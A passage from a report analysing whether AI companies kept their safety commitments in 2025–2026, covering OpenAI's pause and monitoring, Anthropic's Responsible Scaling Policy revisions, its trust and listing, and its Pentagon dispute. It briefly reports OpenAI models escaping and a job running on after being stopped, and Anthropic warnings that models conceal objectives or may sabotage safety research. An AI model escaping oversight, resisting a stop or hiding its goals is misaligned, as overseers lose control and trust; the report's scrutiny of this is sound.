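But OpenAI announced its first pause before any of this became public. It may have expected trouble, since its executives already had to meet Bonta's office every quarter, but the incident itself is a simpler explanation for the pause. Legal pressure better explains how much OpenAI published later. It announced the embedded assessors on the day of the lawsuit, and *Managing frontier AI risk* followed two days afterwards. Still, the timing proves little, because a company can't arrange in a single day for four organisations to work inside it, and Anthropic had promised something similar two months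 before.

OpenAI's own tests of Astra helped cause the August slowdown, which is evidence of recovery. A safety framework is supposed to slow development after a worrying result, before the model does any harm. However, the evidence for a reaction is stronger, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring only after models had escaped and built a fast central stop only after a job had kept running for two and a half hours. These changes are revision rather than drift, because OpenAI had learned that its old safeguards were inadequate. But people who supported OpenAI as a careful developer hoped it would find such weaknesses before its models attacked somebody.

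If OpenAI has recovered its caution, it should pause again over a bad test result, without an accident, and should keep funding its monitoring after a year without incidents. If it was mainly reacting, the monitoring will shrink and the reviews will get shorter as people forget July. If it was mainly trying to satisfy regulators, it will protect the measures that officials can see and neglect the others, especially if it wins or settles the lawsuit. Figures on safety staff and computing power would help distinguish these explanations, as would reports that the embedded assessors could publish without OpenAI's approval.

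OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). If OpenAI removes the clause about careless rivals, or lets an outsider decide when a model is Critical, it will have less freedom to loosen the rules the next time they become burdensome.

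## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2026

When Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic from OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic had already promised in writing to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. That November, it told investors that it had met a threshold for AI-driven research. The promise would have been hardest to keep at a very similar threshold.

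### The belief that Anthropic would stay behind

Before Anthropic had a written policy, some of its supporters thought it had made a simpler promise, not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood this to be the company's explicit policy. The writer Gwern Branwen discussed Anthropic's plans with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in October 2022. Branwen came away thinking that the company would build frontier models for its own research but release only second-best ones, and would catch up after somebody else had moved first.

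Anthropic's early releases fitted this account. Claude 2 was weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. But in March 2024, Anthropic advertised Claude 3 Opus as better than GPT-4 on standard tests. People who had believed in the promise said that Anthropic had broken it.

Some defenders replied that the new model was only slightly better than GPT-4, which was a year old, and worse than a later version of it. The post *Anthropic AI made the right call* defended the release even if it did advance the frontier. It argued that OpenAI could charge high prices in a large market if it alone had the best model. If several companies have comparable models, investors can't tell who will win, so they split their money. This argument is hard to test, and it would justify Anthropic in matching its rivals at every step instead of staying behind them.

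Anthropic employees have said that staying behind was never an explicit commitment, though it may have been the company's general aim for a while. They may well be right, because nobody has produced a document containing the promise. Amodei may have described a plan that his listeners took for a promise, or he may have been content to let them think so. Without the original wording, outsiders can't show drift here. But an important investor was relying on something that Anthropic did not consider binding, which is a good reason to look closely at the promises it did write down. One employee described the company's later strategy as scaling up and releasing models only within the limits of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the restraint that some people had expected from staying behind now depended on that policy.

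### A rule with a stop at the end

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first safety framework of its kind, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The policy made if-then commitments that tied capability thresholds, set in advance, to increasingly strict sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

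ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. If tests showed that a new model could guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus, Anthropic would need filters that block such help even when users try to get around them. It would also need enough security to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. If the filters were ready but the security needed four more months, Anthropic would have to delay the model for four months, even if rivals released theirs.

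The first version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless and clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version's exception was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then press the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar clause about careless rivals six months later.

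From October 2024, the promise to pause had a major exception. Williams and Freund found it in a footnote, and few readers seem to have noticed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### Smaller changes, 2024–2025

The second version also changed Anthropic's tests and thresholds. Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter one had forced its teams to rush. It would now have to argue that a model was well short of each threshold, instead of running tests chosen in advance. It added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research and relaxed the one for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Models that reached the relaxed threshold had automatically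 needed stronger safeguards, but now they needed only more testing.

At the same time, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Few companies volunteer such details, and a year of running the tests gave Anthropic evidence about how to run them. But Anthropic also concluded that it needed more flexibility and relaxed the deadline it had missed.

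In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to define each safety level before it reached the one below. Under that promise, it would have had to define ASL-4 before any model needed ASL-3. This would have stopped Anthropic from writing the rules when it already knew how burdensome they would be. That May it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having published a definition of ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from the newsletter *Obsolete*, accused the company of releasing a risky model without meeting its earlier requirements. The article later added that Anthropic had recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from its list of versions. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, though where few people would look.

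Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. The ASL-3 security standard had previously required protection against all dishonest employees except highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered its standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. He doubted that the change was minor, because nobody outside the company knew how many employees counted as sophisticated insiders. He also thought theft would matter a great deal once models could automate AI research.

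Anthropic had given its reasons in the policy's change log, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reproduces. It argued that helping amateurs make weapons is dangerous because many people might do it, and that amateurs are more likely to trick the model than to steal it. Few employees could steal the weights in any case. With models that automate research, it mainly worried about sabotage by the models themselves.

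This reasoning is plausible for the weapons threshold but weaker for the research threshold, where a less careful developer could do a lot with a stolen model. Anthropic could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it last revised the list of attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. It made the change a week before the standard first applied to one of its models, so the change looks more like a small drift than a revision.

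The policy did restrain Anthropic in that same month. The company was not sure that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. Karnofsky, who worked on the policy inside Anthropic, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy. The filters needed work from many teams with other priorities, and they annoyed customers when they blocked harmless requests.

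### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). For each threshold, a table in the new policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of its rivals, and those the whole industry would need to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second set alone.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most from its own plans for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It recommends that the industry be able to argue strongly that nobody, including people backed by the most powerful states, will be much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing such a model. Developers would also have to guard against their own staff, up to the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, record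 and monitor all its critical development work, test its models' values systematically, and publish the results. These activities are useful, but Anthropic could complete them all without making the model safe enough to meet its recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic dropped three promises in this rewrite:

- It no longer promises to stop if it can't keep risks acceptable.
- It moved protection against theft by states from its own requirements to the industry's.
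- It no longer promises a written case that it has dealt with the risks of a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job.

Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explaining why. It did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and it promised to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

Some promises to delay remain in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt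 at a similar cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Most of the time, neither promise to delay will apply. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are within six months of each other, one rival is careful, and little is known about the other rival. Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead and can't show that everyone else is safe, so it has not promised to stop. The entry argument describes roughly this situation.

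In place of the old promise, Anthropic offered to publish more. It would keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" and publicly grade itself on them. Every three to six months it would publish a Risk Report on its released models and its more dangerous internal ones, explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of its directors. An outside reviewer must publish an assessment when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

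### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as the latest on 2 December.

In version 3.1, Anthropic responded to the criticism over pausing. It now says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer even where no promise requires it. This expresses an intention but adds no obligation. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

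In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose every place where it removes information from a public report, but it also reduced the number of employees who see the full reports. Previously, all regular staff were supposed to receive them, and now at least 200 people must. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew.

It also redefined the threshold for automated research, for the second time in four months. One way to meet it is for AI to progress at twice its normal pace. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows ninefold, so doubling the pace means fitting two years' growth, a factor of 81, into one. Automated research must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase in pace, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. The threshold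 is not met if AI tools help enormously but something else slows progress, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

### Anthropic meets its own threshold

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had determined that it met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Anthropic had narrowed the definition in July, when it was already close to meeting it, which looks bad, but it still declared the threshold met under the narrower definition.

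Williams and Freund noted that version 3.0's threshold matched Anthropic's earlier measure of its highest level of research ability. Karnofsky wrote in February that people generally took that level to require protection against theft by state-backed programmes. He said the company's leaders thought they had a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then except to pause, perhaps for years, or to slow down almost as much. Under the old policy, Anthropic would probably now have to choose between stopping and using its exception for careless rivals, whereas the new one requires it to carry out its plans and report on them.

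The episode also supports one of Karnofsky's arguments for the change. He thought the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that it had reached a threshold, because admitting it might mean a ruinous pause. Now that reaching a threshold has few consequences, Anthropic has admitted to reaching one on the basis of forecasts, before any released model had clearly met it.

The outside review worked fairly well too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of the relevant section of the August Risk Report. The public version said that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97, and said the public version understated the acceleration. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards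 thinking it had not. The public would have learned none of this under the 2025 policy.

But Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its November decision, and METR could not reveal the ones it had seen. Zinner found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who follows the company's safety policy could easily have missed it.

### Why Anthropic says it had to change

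Anthropic's first argument is that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. By Anthropic's account, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

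This is a real discovery, but Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause despite it. In May 2025 Anthropic dealt with the same uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It could do this because it already had those safeguards. If the next set would take years to build, the same precaution would mean pausing for years over a danger that might not exist.

The second argument is that no company can build some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. That description concerns RAND's fifth level of security, but the next level of Anthropic's old policy corresponded to the fourth, so the example supports the argument less than it seems to. Still, Karnofsky did not think the company could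 reach the fourth level in time either.

The third argument, a familiar one, is that a pause would hand the lead to careless rivals. Karnofsky adds that in the current political climate, pausing alone would make Anthropic look deluded, and that the leader of a race is the most credible person to propose a draw. He accepts that a pause might be right in some circumstances, but doesn't think anyone can specify them in advance.

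Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They set out three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise, honour it and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

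The new goals have had some effect. Anthropic aimed to have, by January 2027, an internal method that was as good at finding ways around its weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, nearly three months early.

### The case against the change

Critics mainly complain that Anthropic encouraged people to treat the policy as binding. One recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that it tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus resisting the Sirens. Some of these conversations were about whether Anthropic had broken its supposed promise not to advance the frontier. Employees answered that this had only been a vague intention, and that the policy was the real commitment. Another critic said that people had made career decisions because of the policy.

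Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He said he had never expected the policy to lead to a voluntary pause, and that his own writing had always mentioned exceptions. But he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, and he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund likewise think Anthropic failed to correct it. An exception in a footnote does not excuse the company if its own staff were telling people the rule would hold.

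The critics also point out that Anthropic kept the promise while it required filters and ordinary security, and gave it up when it was about to require something much more expensive. Karnofsky acknowledges this, arguing that a safety policy should reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain" and that the old one had stopped doing so. He also said that the political climate had been clear for some time and that no new discovery about it had prompted the change.

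Another basic objection to the entry argument is that carefulness isn't a permanent quality of a developer, and people can only judge it by what the developer does. If Anthropic moves as fast as the careless companies to keep them from getting ahead, it is hard to say in what sense it is still the careful one. Its filters, research and unusually frank reports are real differences in how it builds dangerous models, but the promise to pause was about whether it would build them at all.

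Williams and Freund add that if no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should be campaigning hard for laws that stop everyone. In February they thought its efforts fell short, but it has since done more. It plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that safety depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The Russian news outlet RBC reported that he wants a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days after the training of each new frontier model. Such a law would restore part of what Anthropic gave up and also bind its rivals.

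### What is weaker and what is stronger

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, in force in December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Stop, unless a rival is careless | Stop only if clearly ahead, or if all rivals are demonstrably safe | Weaker |
| Protection against theft by states | Required at a higher level | Recommended to the industry | Weaker |
| Models that automate research | Written case that the risks are under control | Security research, monitoring and reports | Weaker |
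| ASL-3 protections against weapons | Required | Required whatever rivals do | Slightly stronger |
| Public account of overall risk | Reports tied to particular models | Every three to six months, including some internal models | Stronger |
| Outside review | Expert advice to the company | Published review in some cases; the Trust can ask for more | Stronger |
| Rivals' better safeguards | No promise | Significant effort to match them | Stronger |

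The promise to pause meets all three tests of drift. People relied on it, and Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment. Anthropic removed it and replaced it with goals and reports, which can inform the public about a dangerous model but can't hold one back. Its reasons were the burden of safeguards and the behaviour of rivals and governments. Anthropic had also learned that its tests of models were imprecise, but that is as much a reason for more caution about powerful models as for less.

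Most of the 2024 changes to testing were revision, as were the new reports and the Trust's power over reviews. Anthropic also loosened the promise publicly, before it had to break it, and published its reasons at length. This openness makes the company's statements about its models easier to believe, but it doesn't give anyone outside Anthropic a way to make the company pause.

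## Anthropic's trust, Pentagon dispute and stock-market listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest thing the company has to an outside check. The trustees cannot order a pause, but they choose most of the directors, who can. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, its founders gained a majority of the votes on most other questions, so the trust now shares control with them. By then the company had spent nine months in a dispute with the US military over two uses of Claude that Anthropic refused to allow. The dispute is the best evidence so far that Anthropic will keep a commitment when doing so is expensive.

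### How the trust was supposed to work

Anthropic's founders thought that becoming a public benefit corporation was not enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue such a company's directors. Their solution, described in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), was to create "a different kind of stockholder".

Five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic hold Class T shares, which let them elect and remove some of the company's directors. They were to elect one of the board's five directors at first, then two, and finally three, a majority. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company.

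Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business. For example, they could ensure that its leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against theft by nation states, rather than prioritize being first to market. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own requirement to guard against such theft, and the trust did not prevent it from doing so.

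Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trust serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected that purpose. Only the company, and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, can enforce the trust's terms. The lawyers also note that trustees can request any information they reasonably need, but that the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets.

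Critics worried that stockholders could bully the trustees by using their right to enforce the trust's rules. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later cited an independent adviser who said this right is normal under Delaware law and matters only if trustees break those rules. The more important weakness is that Anthropic's trust, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, is not a charity, so no attorney general has a similar right.

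### Late appointments and changing trustees

Anthropic planned for the trust to elect its first director in September 2023, but it announced the appointment of Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, only in May 2024. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which is based on a copy of the company's charter obtained from the state of Delaware, reports that the trust was due to gain the right to elect three of the five directors in November 2024. Anthropic did not announce that the trust's appointees made up a majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

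This was within the four-year deadline Anthropic had set in 2023. However, the trust's appointees were apparently still a minority when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, fifteen months after the trust had gained the right to appoint a majority.

The trust's majority in April 2026 may have depended on counting an executive whom the trust was supposed to help oversee. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman (2024), *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, readers tried to work out which directors Anthropic was counting and concluded that one was probably Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder. They believe that her seat had passed into the trust's control and that the trust never replaced her. Kreps left the board in May, five weeks after the announcement, and by the readers' count the trust's appointees then held three of six seats.

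The trustees have changed even more than the directors. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in April 2024 to work for the US government. They were the two trustees who knew most about AI safety, and neither had been replaced by the end of May 2024.

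The later trustees are distinguished in other fields. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security. The list does not include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, an expert in law and international affairs whose appointment Anthropic had announced earlier, and one seat was empty.

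The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. National security and economics are relevant to Anthropic's work, but none of the four trustees has worked on the technical question of whether a model is safe. If executives told them that a model was safe and some of the company's researchers disagreed, the trustees would need an outside expert to tell them whom to believe.

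### The shareholders' power to end the trust

Anthropic also let a large enough super-majority of stockholders change or abolish the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a "failsafe", reasoning that the trust was an experiment and that few people get such a thing right the first time.

For about a year Anthropic did not say how large the super-majority had to be. AI Lab Watch found the answer in the charter. From November 2025, stockholders could change the trust's powers in either of two ways:

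- with 85% of all the votes; or
- with 75% of the founders' voting shares, half of the shares from the first big funding round, and 75% of the other investors' voting shares.

Both routes also needed the support of 75% of the board, which means four directors on a board of five. Once the trust had filled its three seats, at least two of its appointees would have had to agree. This protected the trust much better than Anthropic's vague description had suggested. But the trust agreement also governs the trust, and it was still secret when AI Lab Watch examined the charter. It might have contained an easier route.

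Jesse Fried, who with Idan Reiter has warned that mission-minded directors can do too much, considers this "kill switch" the best feature of the design. He told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that he expects the trustees to back off if investors really dislike their plans. Stein-Perlman makes the same prediction but considers the switch a serious flaw, because the threat of removal could stop the trustees from acting against stockholders' interests even if nobody carries it out. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

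They are describing the same effect, and whether it is good depends on what the trust is for. An investor who fears a repeat of November 2023 at OpenAI should welcome it. Someone who supported Anthropic expecting it to stay careful under investor pressure should not, because investors could dismiss the people meant to resist that pressure.

### Who controls the listed company

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, changed who holds this power. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, only one of which is for sale to the public.

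| Holder | Class of shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | One Class T share, with no economic rights | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, now four of seven |
| A company owned by the seven founders | One Class F share, with no economic rights | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other three directors |
| Employees other than the founders | Class E, with no economic rights | Certain limited matters only |
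| The public, and the founders' own holdings | Class A | At most 49.9% on general matters |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Class N | None, unless the law requires it |

Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. The seven founders have voting control while owning roughly a tenth of the company, based on Lichtenberg's report that each has about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would reduce their combined stake to about 2% without changing their voting power.

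In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) likewise found that nobody can change the structure without substantial agreement from several parties. Public shareholders cannot change it alone, because their share of the vote can never exceed 49.9%.

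The trust can protect Anthropic's founders from investors, but it can restrain the founders only as long as employees let it. Suppose the trust's four directors want to hold back a new model for a year and investors object. If the founders agree with the delay, the investors can do little except sell their shares. If the founders want to release the model, they cannot simply dismiss the four directors, but they can ask employees to help them take away the trust's powers.

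Anthropic's employees could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and they now have votes. Many joined because of the company's stance on safety and might well refuse to help founders who had stopped caring about it. But a year's delay would reduce the value of their own shares.

Two smaller rules could shift control away from the founders. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow the split of the Class A votes. With three founders in favour of a motion, three against and one undecided, public shareholders would decide. Founders are most likely to split like this over a hard safety question, which is when a supporter of the company would least want investors to decide. The special share also disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. The trust's share never expires, and Mowshowitz expects the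 trust to run Anthropic after that.

It is still unclear who at Anthropic would decide whether to release a dangerous model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, in its prospectus, Anthropic says the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for such decisions to go to the board. OpenAI's rules are stricter, at least on paper, because its foundation's safety committee can halt a release.

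Whether the founders' new votes count as drift depends on whom the trust was meant to guard against. If it was meant to guard only against investors, the listing made Anthropic's commitments safer, and few companies have gone public while giving share buyers so little power. But the listing made the commitments less safe if the trust was also meant to guard against the founders, who needed other investors' help to change it under the old charter and now need only their own employees' help. Andy Matuschak's objection about founders' own incentives has no strong answer in Anthropic's current structure, apart from the seven founders' character and their pledge to give most of the money away.

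### What Anthropic told its new investors

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks. The company warned that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that its models perform more and more of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It added that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

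On the first page, Anthropic told investors about its duties as a public benefit corporation. This disclosure could help a cautious board later, because shareholders who complain about an expensive delay will find it hard to argue that the company didn't warn them.

Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible, playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that the other measures it supports for slowing frontier development would have to apply across the industry. It also described using AI to improve AI as central to its business, and said it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Its old policy would have required some of its strongest safeguards for AI that could automate AI research.

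The statement in the prospectus about not slowing down alone is more informative than most of what Anthropic has published about pausing. A prospectus is a sales document, but a company that hides a serious risk from investors can expect lawsuits. If Anthropic's leaders thought it at all likely that they would stop training models while rivals carried on, they had a strong legal reason to say so.

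Anthropic has also made a pause harder to afford. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and at that rate $800 billion is almost twelve years of revenue. The company can reasonably expect to meet these commitments as it grows, since its revenue rose by 45% in those three months and it had $131 billion in hand. But it needs that growth to continue, and a long pause would interrupt it while the payments still came due.

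### The Pentagon dispute

According to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026), Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and loosened some of its usual terms for national security work. It kept two prohibitions, on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the events that followed from the appeals court's opinion:

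1. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
2. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days.
3. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
4. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk.
5. On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

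President Trump also said in February that he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had designated it a risk under two laws. In August a federal court in California largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one, holding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk to national security.

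On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had not given the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse noted that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

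The designation could cost Anthropic far more than one contract. Companies that supply the military now have to worry about their own use of Claude, and in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advised considering dropping Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the litigation ends, and that customers might delay buying, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts.

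### The refusal compared with the dropped pause

Hegseth delivered his ultimatum on the same day that Anthropic published the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its promise to pause. Within three days, the company had risked a fight with the US government to keep another safety commitment.

Anthropic deserves a lot of credit for the refusal. It refused when nobody could be sure how far the government would go, and it has kept to that position through a presidential order, a defeat in court and a stock-market listing. It also did not give in to the argument it had accepted about pausing. If Anthropic won't help with autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can buy from a developer with fewer scruples, so the refusal may change only who supplies the model. Anthropic evidently does not abandon every commitment that a careless rival could make pointless.

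But a pause of a year or more would harm Anthropic far more than the refusal did. The refusal lost it customers, but the contract was worth about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Even with the wider damage, revenue grew quickly that quarter, and the company released stronger models and raised money from the public soon afterwards. With a long pause, Anthropic would lose its place among frontier developers, which a careful developer must keep according to the entry argument.

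Giving in would also have hurt Anthropic. The two prohibitions were short and specific, and an official was publicly demanding that Anthropic drop them by a certain date, so employees and customers would have known immediately if it had. The promise to pause had no such deadline, and Anthropic itself decided whether its models had reached the thresholds that would have required a pause. It could drop that promise before any model reached them, and lose some reputation but no revenue.

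The dispute is therefore some evidence that Anthropic will keep a clear rule even when doing so loses it a large customer or makes it a powerful enemy. It does little to predict what the company would do if its best model looked dangerous while two rivals were a few months behind. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, one reader doubted that Amazon and Google would have invested billions in a company that might stop for months or years. Another replied that they might simply think a pause unlikely. Both assumed that the investors did not expect one, and Anthropic has since told its new shareholders that it does not plan to slow down alone.

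## Google DeepMind and xAI inside larger companies

Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose, two months after Anthropic refused the same condition for Claude. The founders of DeepMind, which builds Gemini, had reportedly made a limit on military use a condition of selling their company to Google in 2014. DeepMind has had a single owner since that sale, and xAI has had one since February 2026, when Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed it. Neither lab has to persuade outside investors to accept a cautious decision, but its owner can make it abandon a promise.

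### What DeepMind's founders asked of Google

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had his own version of the entry argument. He hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by bringing the best developers into a single team, according to a *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. A team with no serious rivals could slow down whenever its work looked dangerous. Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a report on the sale and its aftermath.

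DeepMind's founders reportedly required Google to create an independent ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders don't know its exact wording or whether the founders could later waive these terms.

The ethics board achieved very little. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from July 2026, quotes a timeline by Andreas Kirsch in which the board held one informal meeting in 2015 and then more or less ceased to exist. This seems to be the meeting at SpaceX that Mallaby describes, which Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended. Both then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis was angry that they had listened to DeepMind's plans before doing so.

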